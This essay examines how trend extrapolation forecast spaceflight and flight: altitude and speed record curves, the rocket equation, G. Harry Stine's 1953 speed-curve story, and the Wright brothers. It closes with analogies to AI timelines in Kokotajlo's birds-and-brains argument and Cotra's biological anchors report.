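Suppose a forecaster assumes that the human record will go on doubling at its recent rate. If the record stands at h and doubles every D years, the wait until it reaches the moon is

wait = D × log₂(377,349/h)

| Baseline | Years per doubling | Doublings left | Forecast | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to balloon, 11 to 22 km, 1923–1935 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 2104 | 136 |
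| Rocket aircraft, 24 to 51 km, 1951–1961 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 2079 | 111 |
| Spaceflights, 336 to 1,369 km, 1964–1966 | 0.99 | 8.1 | 1974 | 6 |

These calculations use whole years and rounded heights. Using exact figures shifts the top two dates by four or five years and barely changes the last one.

All three forecasts are too late, whereas the first-step fallacy makes forecasts too early. Someone who extended the rocket-aircraft curve at the end of March 1961 would have told people not to expect a trip to the moon in their lifetimes, but Apollo 8 made the trip less than eight years later.

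The forecast of 1974 is close, but it is less impressive than it seems because it rests on three flights in two years. Adding Gagarin's flight moves the date to 1988, and a straight line through the original three flights, in kilometres per year, doesn't reach the moon until about 2690. None of those flights used the Saturn V, the rocket that took Apollo 8 to the moon. It was already under construction by 1966, so a forecaster would have done better to ask when it would be ready.

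### Why balloons and wings run out of air

Air thins by a factor of e (about 2.7) for roughly every 8 kilometres of height. A balloon floats when the air it displaces weighs as much as the balloon with its gas and load. To float 8 kilometres higher at the same total weight, it needs about 2.7 times the volume. Doubling the record from 22 to 44 kilometres takes e^(22/8), or about 16 times the volume. The next doubling, to 88 kilometres, takes about 240 times the volume, and the one after that about 60,000 times. The actual increases are even larger, because a bigger balloon has more skin to lift.

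So balloonists could never have kept doubling the record every twelve years. The highest anyone has gone by balloon is 41 kilometres, in 2014. If the record had kept growing at the rate it did between 1923 and 1935, it would have passed 2,000 kilometres by then. Balloons without passengers have gone higher, but their record rose only from 51.8 kilometres in 1972 to 53.7 in 2013.

Wings have a similar problem, because lift is proportional to the density of the air times the square of the speed. An aeroplane therefore has to fly about 1.65 times as fast for every 8 kilometres it climbs. By this rule, one that takes off at 250 kilometres an hour would need to reach orbital speed, at which it would no longer need wings, by about 75 kilometres up. Its engine would fail for lack of oxygen well below that height. The aeroplane is "a creature and a captive of the atmosphere", in the words of *The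 Lure, the Lock, the Key*, a chapter from NASA's history of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space.

A rocket carries its own oxidiser, the substance its fuel needs to burn, and doesn't push against the air, so it can work in a vacuum. *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (2026), a centenary essay that borrows Goddard's title, describes a 1920 editorial in which the New York Times denied this. Goddard had already tested it by firing small steel rocket chambers inside a container with most of the air pumped out. They recoiled about as hard as they did in the open air.

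### What it takes to leave

The arithmetic of rockets starts from the conservation of momentum. Hohmann (1925), in *The Attainability of Heavenly Bodies*, sets it out for a vehicle of mass m in empty space. If the vehicle throws a small mass dm backward at speed c, the rest of it gains a speed of c × dm/m. As the propellant burns, m shrinks, so each kilogram thrown out adds more speed than the one before. Adding up all the small gains gives the rocket equation:

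v = c × ln(m₀/m₁), or equivalently m₀/m₁ = e^(v/c)

Here m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ is the mass at the end, v is the speed gained and c is the exhaust speed. Goddard's best steel chambers had an exhaust speed of almost 8,000 feet a second, or 2.4 kilometres a second. At that exhaust speed, a rocket has to weigh 2.7 times as much at the start as at the end to gain 2.4 kilometres a second, 7.4 times as much to gain twice that speed, and 20 times as much to gain three times that speed.

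The table below shows what different trips require. It leaves out air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the thrust a rocket uses to hold itself up while its engines fire. The higher exhaust speed, 4.1 kilometres a second, is about that of the Saturn V's hydrogen-burning upper stages.

| Trip | Energy per kg (MJ) | Speed needed (km/s) | Mass ratio, exhaust 2.4 km/s | Mass ratio, exhaust 4.1 km/s |
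|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up to 22 km | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Straight up to 100 km | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Orbit at 200 km | 32 | 8.0 | 28 | 7.1 |
| Straight up to 377,349 km | 62 | 11.1 | 102 | 15 |

Reaching an altitude of 100 kilometres, a common definition of the edge of space, takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram. Reaching and staying in low orbit takes about 33 times as much. Almost all of the extra energy goes into sideways speed, because a spacecraft in orbit is falling around the Earth and must move sideways at 7.8 kilometres a second to keep missing the ground.

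Reaching the moon, however, takes less than twice the energy of reaching orbit. In 1961 Gagarin reached less than a thousandth of Apollo 8's distance, but he already had more than half the energy that the longer trip required. On a chart of altitude, his flight looks like the very beginning of the journey.

The shape of the altitude curve near the end has the same cause. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile fired straight up at speed v rises to

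h = R × v²/(vₑ² − v²)

where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres, and vₑ is the escape speed, 11.2 kilometres a second. At 2 kilometres a second it gets to about 210 kilometres, at 4 to about 930, and at 8 to about 6,700. At 11 it gets to 187,000, and at 11.1 to about 400,000. The last 1 per cent of speed is worth more altitude than all the rest. Rocket engineers could improve speed at a perfectly steady pace and the altitude record would still shoot up at the finish, which is a good reason to plot speed instead. Someone did in 1953, and that curve pointed to orbit within a few years.

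No single rocket can weigh 102 times as much full as empty, because tanks and engines weigh too much. Designers therefore stack rockets and drop each one when it is empty, which multiplies their mass ratios. For example, if a moon rocket must gain 12.5 kilometres a second, allowing for losses, and its exhaust speed is 3 kilometres a second, it needs an overall ratio of about 64. Three stages with a ratio of 4 each provide that.

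### What slow balloons said about the moon

The balloon altitude records available to a forecaster in 1935 were nearly useless as evidence about when people would reach the moon, even though they showed a real trend, carefully measured on the same scale as the goal. The records would have risen at much the same pace whether large rockets were thirty years away or three hundred, so by Bayes' rule they should have left the forecaster's odds almost unchanged.

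People readily accept that a decade of new balloon altitude records would not have brought a trip to the moon closer, but they more easily forget that a decade without records would not have delayed one. A critic who concludes from the height of a tree that the moon must be centuries away commits the first-step fallacy in reverse, by treating low progress on an unrelated measure as evidence that the goal is distant.

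No one broke the human altitude record between 1935 and 1951, although German engineers built the first rocket to reach space, the V-2, during those years. AI Impacts guesses that the record stood because the war drew researchers into more urgent work. The V-2 was part of that work. A society with money and enthusiasm for high-altitude balloons might also have money for rockets, but in this period rockets advanced while the human record did not.

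The forecast also depended heavily on which altitude records were counted. A line through the V-2's record of 1944 and the two-stage flight of 1949 reaches the moon's distance around 1990, almost a century sooner than the rocket-aircraft curve. That is still too late, for the reason given above, but the line is based on the type of machine that would make the trip. Rocket aircraft were built to fly on wings and land again, and their engines burned too briefly and too weakly to get them anywhere near orbit.

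### What rocket engineers could have told a forecaster

A forecaster who rejects the balloon curve has no date for reaching the moon. Better information was in print, but most of it was about whether and how people could get there, with little about when.

Goddard's 1919 paper was the most useful, because it quantified the gap. Ordinary rockets of the time turned only about 2 per cent of their fuel's heat into motion, and their exhaust left at about 1,000 feet a second. With strong steel chambers and tapered nozzles, Goddard raised the efficiency to 64 per cent and the exhaust speed nearly eightfold. Using a cautious effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet a second, he then calculated that a rocket launched from sea level would have to weigh 602 pounds to send one pound away from the Earth for good. (The rocket equation alone gives 189 pounds, so gravity and air resistance roughly triple the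 weight.) Starting from a 15,000-foot mountain reduced the weight to 438 pounds, but halving the exhaust speed raised it to 351,000. He noted that reaching the moon would require a rocket only slightly lighter than one that escaped the Earth altogether.

He also worked out how to prove that a rocket had reached the moon. It would carry flash powder to the dark surface of a new moon, and astronomers would look for the flash. After setting off tiny charges in glass tubes and watching them from more than two miles away, he estimated that a rocket of 8 or 10 tons could deliver enough powder for the flash to be clearly visible.

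The paper dates from 1919, when the human altitude record was under 11 kilometres. A reader would have known that chemical fuels were good enough in principle, that exhaust speed mattered most, and that the remaining problem was to build a very large rocket consisting almost entirely of propellant.

Altitude would have been a very poor guide to progress towards spaceflight. When Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926, it rose 12.5 metres, about half the height AI Impacts gives for a good rock throw. Aeroplanes were by then flying nearly a thousand times as high as the rocket, but developing them further would not have led to spaceflight.

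The theory spread in the 1920s. In 1923 Hermann Oberth, who later inspired a generation of German rocket builders, described how to put a satellite into orbit, and Hohmann's 1925 book covered voyages to other planets. By 1943 the V-2, which weighed 34,000 pounds fuelled, reached about 3,500 miles an hour (1.6 kilometres a second), or 14 per cent of the speed needed to reach the moon. The human altitude record was then 0.006 per cent of the distance to the moon.

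*U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49* records that Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, told American interrogators in 1945 that multistage rockets could orbit the Earth. A Navy committee recommended a satellite programme that October. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), written for the Air Force, concluded that it was feasible to start designing a satellite, eleven years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

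But a forecaster who consulted experts would also have heard from Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who told Congress just after the war that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was impossible "and will be impossible for many years". The Soviet Union had one in 1957. Bush had better information than almost anybody, so a forecaster could not have known in advance to trust the RAND engineers instead.

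The timing depended on military decisions that rocket equations don't cover. According to *The Lure, the Lock, the Key*, the United States relied on bombers to deliver nuclear weapons and was slow to pay for big rockets. The Soviet Union had no comparable bomber fleet, so it pursued long-range rockets early, before it had a nuclear weapon to put on them. Someone in 1946 could have worked out from rocketry that reaching orbit was a matter of engineering and money, and that reaching the moon took less than twice as much energy. That would have been enough to reject 2104 as the date for reaching the moon, but not to predict that it would happen in 1968.

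### After Apollo

Later crews who orbited the moon went almost exactly as far as Apollo 8. Apollo 13 went further, reaching 400,171 kilometres in 1970, because an accident on board kept it from entering lunar orbit and it swung wide around the far side. Nobody broke that record for 56 years because no government would pay to send people anywhere further.

Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the moon, passed Apollo 13's distance record on 6 April 2026 and returned safely four days later (NASA, *Artemis II Return to Earth*, 2026). Its farthest point was 252,760 miles (about 406,800 kilometres) from Earth, less than 2 per cent beyond the old record, according to Straight Arrow News' *Artemis II reaches record-setting distance from Earth in moon mission*. The curve through the flights of 1964 to 1966 predicted the date of reaching the moon to within six years, but extended to 2026,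 it gives a distance of hundreds of millions of light years.

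## The 1953 speed curve that predicted orbit and then near-infinite speed

Orbital speed is about 17,500 miles an hour, so a forecaster can extend a curve of speed records to estimate when a vehicle will reach it. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a 1961 essay by the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine, describes how officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research did this in 1953. They plotted the highest speeds that people had reached by any means and extended the curve. They predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, about 25,000 miles an hour, shortly afterwards.

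The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. Less than two weeks later, Zwicky's metal pellets probably exceeded escape velocity, and a Soviet probe, Luna 1, reached it in January 1959. If Stine's account is accurate, the officers did better than almost every expert who published a forecast, including Stine.

### What the experts expected

Salter (1952), *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes*, was probably the first serious discussion of human spaceflight in American academic and engineering circles. The editors who later reprinted it write that few scientists outside rocketry took the idea seriously until the mid to late 1950s. Judith Merril, who reprinted Stine's essay in an anthology, doubted that even a hundred people in August 1957 had rational grounds to expect a moon landing in their lifetimes. Her introduction collects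 several timetables from the next few years.

| Forecaster | When | Person in space | Space station | Person to the moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, director of a planetarium | Shortly after Sputnik | By 1968 | 1980 | About 2000 |
| Stine | After Sputnik | 1967 | 1970 | No date |
| *Look* magazine | Early 1958 | 1970–1980 | No date | 1990s |
| *Look* magazine | January 1960 | By end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
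| What happened | | 1961 | 1971 | 1968 (orbit), 1969 (landing) |

Both *Look* timetables pooled the opinions of well-informed people. Within two years, their forecasts had become at least nine years earlier for the first person in orbit and more than twenty years earlier for the moon, and both of the new dates were right. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were building crewed spacecraft, so the magazine's sources could estimate when particular machines would be ready. They still made mistakes, such as expecting the American satellite Echo in 1963, when it actually went up eight months after the article appeared.

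### Redrawing the curve

Stine lists the speeds that went into the curve. He gives the last two only as Mach numbers (multiples of the speed of sound), so the table uses the speeds the pilots reached.

| Year | Means of travel | Miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Running | 10 |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 |
| 1800 | Sailing ship | 40 |
| 1830 | Early locomotive | 10 |
| 1903 | First aeroplane | 30 |
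| 1905 | Express train | 128 |
| 1920s | Aeroplane | 200 |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 |
| 1947 | Rocket aircraft, Mach 1 | 700 |
| 1952 (should be 1953) | Rocket aircraft, Mach 2 | 1,291 |

Some of these figures are rough. Sailing ships in 1800 were much slower than 40 miles an hour, and George Stephenson's *Rocket* had already reached almost 30 in 1829. The most important error is the date of Mach 2, which the test pilot Scott Crossfield first reached in November 1953.

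An exponential through the last two points doubles every 6.9 years and reaches orbital speed in 1980. Stine says he and other science-fiction writers used a plain exponential and expected spaceflight around 1975, close to the 1980 result. To get 1957, the officers must have used a steeper kind of curve or included rockets without crews. Among those rockets, the V-2 reached about 3,500 miles an hour by 1943, and the American two-stage rocket of 1949 reached about 5,150.

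| Points that the curve passes through | Type of curve | Reaches orbital speed |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, 30,000 BC, and Mach 2, 1953 | Hyperbola | About 2185 |
| Train, 1905, and Mach 2, 1953 | Exponential | 2008 |
| Mach 1, 1947, and Mach 2, 1953 | Exponential | 1980 |
| V-2, 1943, and two-stage rocket, 1949 | Exponential | 1968 |
| Train, 1905, and Mach 2, 1953 | Hyperbola | 1958 |
| Aeroplane, 1939, and two-stage rocket, 1949 | Exponential | 1954 |

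The hyperbola through the train and Mach 2 comes close to the right answer, and closer still with Stine's wrong date for Mach 2, November 1952. With that date, the curve reaches orbital speed in September 1957 and escape velocity in November, just as in his story. It also reaches infinite speed by February 1958.

An officer in 1953 could therefore have honestly drawn a curve that reached orbital speed in 1957, or one that reached it in 1980. The speed records alone would not have been enough to determine which was right.

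### Evidence for the 1953 forecast

Stine published his account more than three years after Sputnik and quotes no document from 1953. He may well have heard the story from Colonel William O. Davis, a former senior officer at the research office who was working closely with him in 1961.

*Science and the Air Force* (Komons, 1966), an official history of the office, confirms some of the background. It describes how Davis tried to interest the Air Force in a small scientific satellite. He was writing memos about it by July 1954, and he thought a satellite would impress people all over the world. The command above him did not want another major project while its ballistic missiles were at a critical stage, and the Navy eventually got the job. A chart showing that orbit was only four years away would have helped someone in Davis's position, and Stine says its purpose was to persuade the Air Force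 to act.

But Komons's chapter on the office's space project does not mention a speed curve, though it draws on an interview that Davis gave eleven days after Sputnik. Davis would have had good reason to bring up a forecast that had just come true. This is weak evidence against the story, since the chapter is about rockets launched from balloons and Komons could have left the curve out.

Later retellings have also embellished the story. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, in The Technium, repeats it and quotes a version by the Australian writer Damien Broderick in which the officers could not believe their eyes. In Kelly's version, the officers want to know which aircraft to buy. He adds that none of the technology for spaceflight existed in 1953, but the V-2 had reached space nine years earlier. Kelly illustrates the story with the official air speed record, which excluded rocket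 aircraft launched from bombers. That record rose from just over 1,000 kilometres an hour in 1947 to 1,215 in 1953, and an exponential curve through those two points would not reach orbital speed until the 2050s.

Even if the story is true, it is weaker evidence for trend curves than it looks, because people remember the curves that worked and forget the ones that failed. Stine thought the office was probably the first to treat such curves as a serious aid to managing research, but the Air Force had been commissioning forecasts for years. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to a report that Theodore von Kármán's committee wrote for the Army Air Forces in 1945. Suppose twenty people drew curves for spaceflight and each had an independent one in ten chance of hitting the right date by luck. The chance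 that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

Forecasts that somebody printed before the outcome avoid this problem. *Look*'s 1960 timetable is one example, and Stine's essay contains several more.

### How a curve reaches infinity

Stine noticed that the speed of each means of transport followed an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off near its practical limit, after which a new one took over. Forecasters call the curve that runs across the tops of these S-curves an envelope curve. A new technology often starts out slower than the one it will overtake. In Stine's list, the first aeroplane flew at 30 miles an hour two years before a train did 128. A forecaster who follows only one technology sees its ceiling and misses the growth that continues along the envelope as long as new technologies keep appearing.

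The shape of the envelope depends on how quickly new technologies replace old ones. Suppose each technology has twice the top speed of the one before. If a new one takes over every 20 years, the envelope is an exponential. If instead each gap is half the last, so 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on, the gaps never add up to more than 40 years. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 years, the speed at the end is infinite, and the envelope is a hyperbola, like the curve that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted to world population. A forecaster who believes in the end date has to believe that inventors will eventually produce a new kind of vehicle every year, then every week, then every second.

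Stine found that the speed records curved upward even on paper with a logarithmic scale for speed. He therefore recommended also using a reversed logarithmic scale for time, which plots the time left before some end date. The chart's maker must choose that date first, and any straight rising line on such paper becomes infinite on it. Stine does not give the end date he used. He says the records curved upward even on this paper, which may be why he thought speed might become infinite ahead of schedule.

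### Infinite speed and the power of the sun

Stine's essay forecasts that crewed vehicles will be capable of "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and perhaps sooner. He had no idea how, but he reasoned that because the curve went to infinity, a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within twenty years, probably within the next few. But the curve could continue only if someone made the breakthrough, so it could not be evidence that someone would.

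If speeds followed a hyperbola that passed through Gagarin's flight in April 1961 and became infinite at the start of 1982, vehicles would reach 1 per cent of the speed of light about three weeks before the end, and the speed of light itself less than five hours before it. Until the last month, then, the records would show little sign of the speeds that made the forecast remarkable.

Another of Stine's curves showed a single person controlling as much energy as the sun produces by 1981. He started from the engine of a family car. If that engine delivers 100 kilowatts, the forecast requires about 72 doublings in twenty years, or one every three to four months. Stine did recognize one difficulty, that anyone who uses energy needs somewhere to get rid of it. One person releasing the sun's entire output on Earth would heat the planet about two billion times as strongly as sunlight does.

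He also wrote that, barring accidents, anyone born after 2000 would live forever, and that the Earth would run out of room for people early in the twenty-first century. He thought it highly probable that researchers had already achieved controlled fusion in the laboratory and that it would be commercial within years. Stine was right, however, to expect a person to reach orbital velocity in 1961, when the spacecraft for it already existed.

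### Broderick's criticism and Stine's reply

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, a forum post containing part of his book *The Spike*, points out that nothing material can travel faster than light. The energy needed to bring a mass m to speed v is

E = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, the square root approaches zero and the energy grows without limit. Broderick puts the energy of a 100-ton ship at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light at more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The formula gives about 150 million, which hardly helps Stine. Broderick jokes that Stine had this covered, thanks to the energy curve, and the sun does produce that much in less than two thousandths of a second. Stine had urged forecasters to consider all the trends together and not one at a time, but in this case one impossible trend merely supplied the fuel for another.

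Broderick mainly objects that these were "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He writes that runners keep breaking records because they eat and train better, but that nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second.

In an earlier post, *Re*, Broderick (1996) recalls asking Stine about the forecasts. Stine replied that science fiction was *still* too conservative, which was also the title of a follow-up article that Broderick found much more muted. In it Stine left out his most extreme trends and predicted that in a hundred years people everywhere would probably be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature. Broderick thought that parts of the future might still resemble Stine's projections, given another fifty or a hundred years.

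The objection that the curve joins unrelated technologies would also rule out a forecast that succeeded. Any envelope curve joins different technologies. The officers' 1953 curve also ran from horses through trains and aeroplanes to rockets, and according to Stine it gave the right date for orbit. The objection therefore doesn't explain why the same procedure could work up to orbital speed and fail completely beyond it.

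### Why the curve worked only as far as orbit

Orbital velocity is a speed, just as the moon's distance is an altitude, so the forecast needed almost no assumption to link the speed curve to orbit.

Militaries were also about to pay for rockets that could reach nearly orbital speed, because they wanted long-range missiles. Ignoring air resistance, a missile needs about 6.8 kilometres a second to hit a target 8,000 kilometres away, and a satellite in low orbit needs 7.8. Work on the American Atlas missile had begun in 1951, and the Soviet government ordered its own intercontinental missile, the R-7, in 1954. Davis's superiors had no time for a satellite because of missiles that could nearly launch one, and it was an R-7 that launched Sputnik.

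A forecaster could have learned roughly when the first satellite would launch without using any curve. According to Komons, the United States announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement in 1956. Davis and a colleague received intelligence reports suggesting that the Soviets would be first by a wide margin.

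Kelly asks how the curve could have accounted for secret Soviet work, and whether it was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy does not fit the history, because the Air Force turned Davis down and the Soviet Union got to orbit first. The speed records contained no information about the secret work. They could show at most that speeds had been rising faster and faster, and the curve probably matched the exact year by luck.

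Military demand for speed ran out at about the same point. A missile moving at close to orbital speed can already reach anywhere on Earth, so generals had little reason to pay for a faster one. In the 1960s the race to the moon created demand for 11 kilometres a second, but nobody was offering to pay for 50. To reach that speed, a chemical rocket with exhaust as fast as that of the Saturn V's upper stages would have had to weigh about 200,000 times as much full as empty. Nobody was offering to pay for near-infinite speed or knew of a way to reach it, and relativity, which physicists had accepted for decades, ruled it out.

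### Speed records since about 1970

The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood since July 1976, when an SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 2,193 miles an hour. The X-15, a rocket aircraft, reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, and no later rocket aircraft has gone faster except the space shuttle when returning from orbit.

Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster for commercial and political reasons. Broderick quotes the futurist FM-2030, who in 1973 expected hypersonic planes to carry people anywhere on the planet in under forty minutes in the late 1980s. Chicago Boyz's *Stalling Progress in Aviation* explains that airliners could fly faster but go slower to save fuel, and that rules against sonic booms restrict supersonic flights to ocean routes. A contributor to *thechnology*, a forum discussion from 1997, asked who in 1970 would have expected noise, pollution and an oil embargo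 to stop progress in aviation. The contributor wrote that when governments tried to stay on the curve anyway, they got Concorde, which lost money.

The record for people in any vehicle is even older. Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles an hour on its way home from the moon in May 1969, according to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026). The Artemis II crew, returning from the same distance in April 2026, reached about 24,664, half a per cent less. The two figures are so close because gravity supplies most of the speed. A capsule that falls to Earth from the distance of the moon arrives at just under escape velocity, whatever rocket launched it. To go much faster, people would have to return from much further away or use engines to speed up on the way home.

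NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* gives a higher figure for Artemis II, 29,839 miles an hour, which is too high. It was converted from the Mach 38.89 that the crew saw on their displays, using the speed of sound at sea level, but sound travels more slowly in the cold air at high altitude. The converted speed would have easily beaten Apollo 10's, but a fall from the moon could not have produced it.

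Uncrewed probes have gone much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour in December 2024, mostly by falling toward the sun, but that is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the speed of light. The Technium describes a talk by Whitesides, at a conference on interstellar travel, that extended the old curve and calculated that vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed. Kelly calls this a "big if" and says the weaknesses of every proposed method were easy to see.

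Before the flight, people expected the Artemis II capsule to re-enter the atmosphere at about 25,000 miles an hour, which could have set a new record. But IFLScience's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records* reports that NASA chose a gentler entry to protect the heat shield. Engineers calculated the new speed from the capsule's path, and initial assessments by NASA (2026) found that they were right to within one mile an hour.

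## Early aeroplanes, brain-sized computers and forecasts from a single input

Brooks used the aeroplane as an example of a machine that will never reach the moon. Before 1903, the aeroplane was itself the distant goal, and forecasters had no powered flights to extrapolate from. They could only measure things that seemed to lead up to flight, such as how far people could glide, how far unmanned models could fly, and how much power an engine produced for its weight.

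All three had been improving. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew steam-driven models much further than Lilienthal glided. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim ran a 3.6-tonne steam aeroplane along a track, and it lifted hard enough to break the guard rail that held it down. Maxim's machine had nearly three times as much power for its total weight as the one Wilbur and Orville Wright flew nine years later.

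| Machine | Year | Longest flight | How it kept its balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's gliders | 1891–1896 | About 250 m | The pilot swung his body |
| Langley's models | 1896 | Nearly 1,500 m | Built-in stability, in calm air |
| Wright glider | 1902 | 190 m | Controls for roll, pitch and yaw |
| Langley's full-size machine | 1903 | None | Built-in stability, with little for the pilot to adjust |
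| Wright Flyer | December 1903 | 260 m | Controls for roll, pitch and yaw |
| Improved Wright Flyer | October 1905 | 39 km | Controls for roll, pitch and yaw |

The Wrights' best flight in December 1903 was about as long as Lilienthal's best glides and less than a fifth as long as Langley's best model flight, so someone tracking distance would have seen nothing remarkable. Engine power per kilogram would have been even more misleading. The engine in Langley's full-size machine delivered about 415 watts per kilogram, nearly four times the Wrights' 110, but the machine fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew.

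The Wrights added control. Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after a gust stalled his glider, and Wilbur reckoned that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years of gliding. In a 1901 lecture to engineers, Wilbur divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He said people could already build good enough wings and engines, and that flying machines would arrive once someone solved the third part. The brothers then tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, made several hundred glides in 1902 and applied for a patent on their control system before they had an engine. Two years after their first powered flights, they were flying 150 times as far.

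Wilbur could not predict from his diagnosis when people would fly. He later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding, he had told Orville it would not happen for fifty years.

### Newcomb's scaling argument

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the time, also looked at what flight required, and argued in magazine articles of 1901 and October 1903 that useful flight was remote and would probably need a new metal or a new force. His main argument was geometric. If a flying machine is made k times as large in every direction, its wing area grows by a factor of k² but its weight grows by a factor of k³, so each square metre of wing has to carry k times as much. A machine that could lift itself as a toy would therefore be too heavy to fly at the size of a carriage.

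The geometry is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice as large in every dimension can stay up by flying about 41 per cent faster, if its engine is good enough. Builders also don't have to enlarge everything in proportion. The Flyer's wings were cloth over a light braced frame, and each square metre carried about 7 kilograms, half as much as an albatross's wing carries.

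Newcomb also asked how a pilot could stop, since a machine that slows down loses lift and falls. This objection was closer to the real difficulty, but by then the Wrights had landed gliders hundreds of times. Newcomb had found a true constraint and assumed that nobody would find a way around it, much as Dreyfus later did with chess.

### Bird muscles and brain-sized networks

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that flight arrived at about the time engines matched the muscles of birds. By analogy, human-level AI may arrive soon after developers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The analogy pairs the following things:

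| Flight | AI |
|---|---|
| Birds prove that flight is possible | Brains prove that general intelligence is possible |
| Engine power for its weight | Size of the network and length of its training |
| Power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle | A human brain trained for a human lifetime |
| Steering and other details, solved within a few years | Whatever brain-sized networks still lack |

The first pairing is sound, and it is also a reply to the common objection that AI must be far away because the brain is efficient, complicated and poorly understood. Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced such a brain even if a simple network ten times as large would do the same job, since a bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. The brain would look mysterious whether or not such a network would work, so by Bayes' rule its mysteries don't change the odds that one would. Birds were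 also mysterious before the Wrights, when observers could not explain how a buzzard soared without flapping.

The second pairing is weaker, because aerodynamics explains why engine power matters and even says how much is enough. In level flight an aeroplane needs

power per kilogram = g × speed × (drag/lift)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 13 metres a second, with lift seven times drag, that comes to about 18 watts per kilogram. The Flyer's engine gave about 26 for each kilogram of the loaded machine, and after losses in the propellers roughly 20 remained. An engineer could have worked this out without looking at a bird. There is no such formula for the computation that human-level AI needs, and Kokotajlo says in a footnote that he has not explained why size and training time should be the key variables.

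The AI threshold is also unclear. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of brain activity comes to 10^24 operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, well past that. But a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that some recent Claude models use about 450 billion parameters at a time. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network and its nearest counterpart to synapses. Developers therefore passed the threshold years ago if it is measured by computation, but are still far from it if it is measured by network size. Kokotajlo deliberately leaves both terms vague.

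The fourth pairing matters most for a forecast. Kokotajlo thinks that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. Later events give this some support. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres there in a clumsy machine with a powerful engine, and by early 1908 pilots in France were flying in circles. As Kokotajlo argues, extra power makes a workable design easier to find, though it doesn't make a bad design work. But Maxim had more than enough power in 1894 and did not fly. The gap between adequate power and controlled flight was about nine years, which is short compared with the history of attempts to fly but long for anyone who expected the details to take "a few years".

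Kokotajlo's test for claims about missing ingredients works well for aircraft control. A sceptic has to show both that the ingredient is necessary and that it won't follow soon after the main input is available. Control was necessary, but the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, solved it in about four years. Kokotajlo also applies the test to the fact that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. This fact alone doesn't support forecasting a long wait, since aeroplanes work even though birds use energy far more efficiently. It would support such a forecast if managing a company or leading an army requires learning quickly from little data, and if larger networks will still learn too slowly. He considers this version a good argument but had not checked its claims.

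He calls the flight case weak evidence, which is fair. It is a single example, and although he guessed before collecting the data that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable, he already knew when people first flew. His figure for bird muscle comes from one species. He asks for a wider survey of machines that people built to do what some animal does, which would show whether flight was typical.

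### How the biological anchors report arrived at a date

The most detailed forecast based on the brain was one that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that wanted to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It put the chance by 2031 at 10 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and the even-odds date in the early 2050s. The method has five steps:

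1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement every year as algorithms improve.
3. Forecast how many operations a dollar will buy.
4. Forecast how many dollars a developer will spend on its largest training run, and multiply by the result of step 3.
5. Find the year in which developers can afford the requirement.

The report is named after the first step, in which Cotra took several guesses from biology. One is the computation of a human lifetime. Another, which *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* examines, is the computation done by every animal with neurons since such animals first evolved, and it comes to more than 10^40 operations. Between these lie estimates for a network that does as much computation per second as a brain:

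training computation = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of examples

The horizon is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be seconds for a conversation or a year for a business plan. Going from one second to a year multiplies the requirement by about 32 million. Cotra weighted each anchor and combined the results into a probability for every year.

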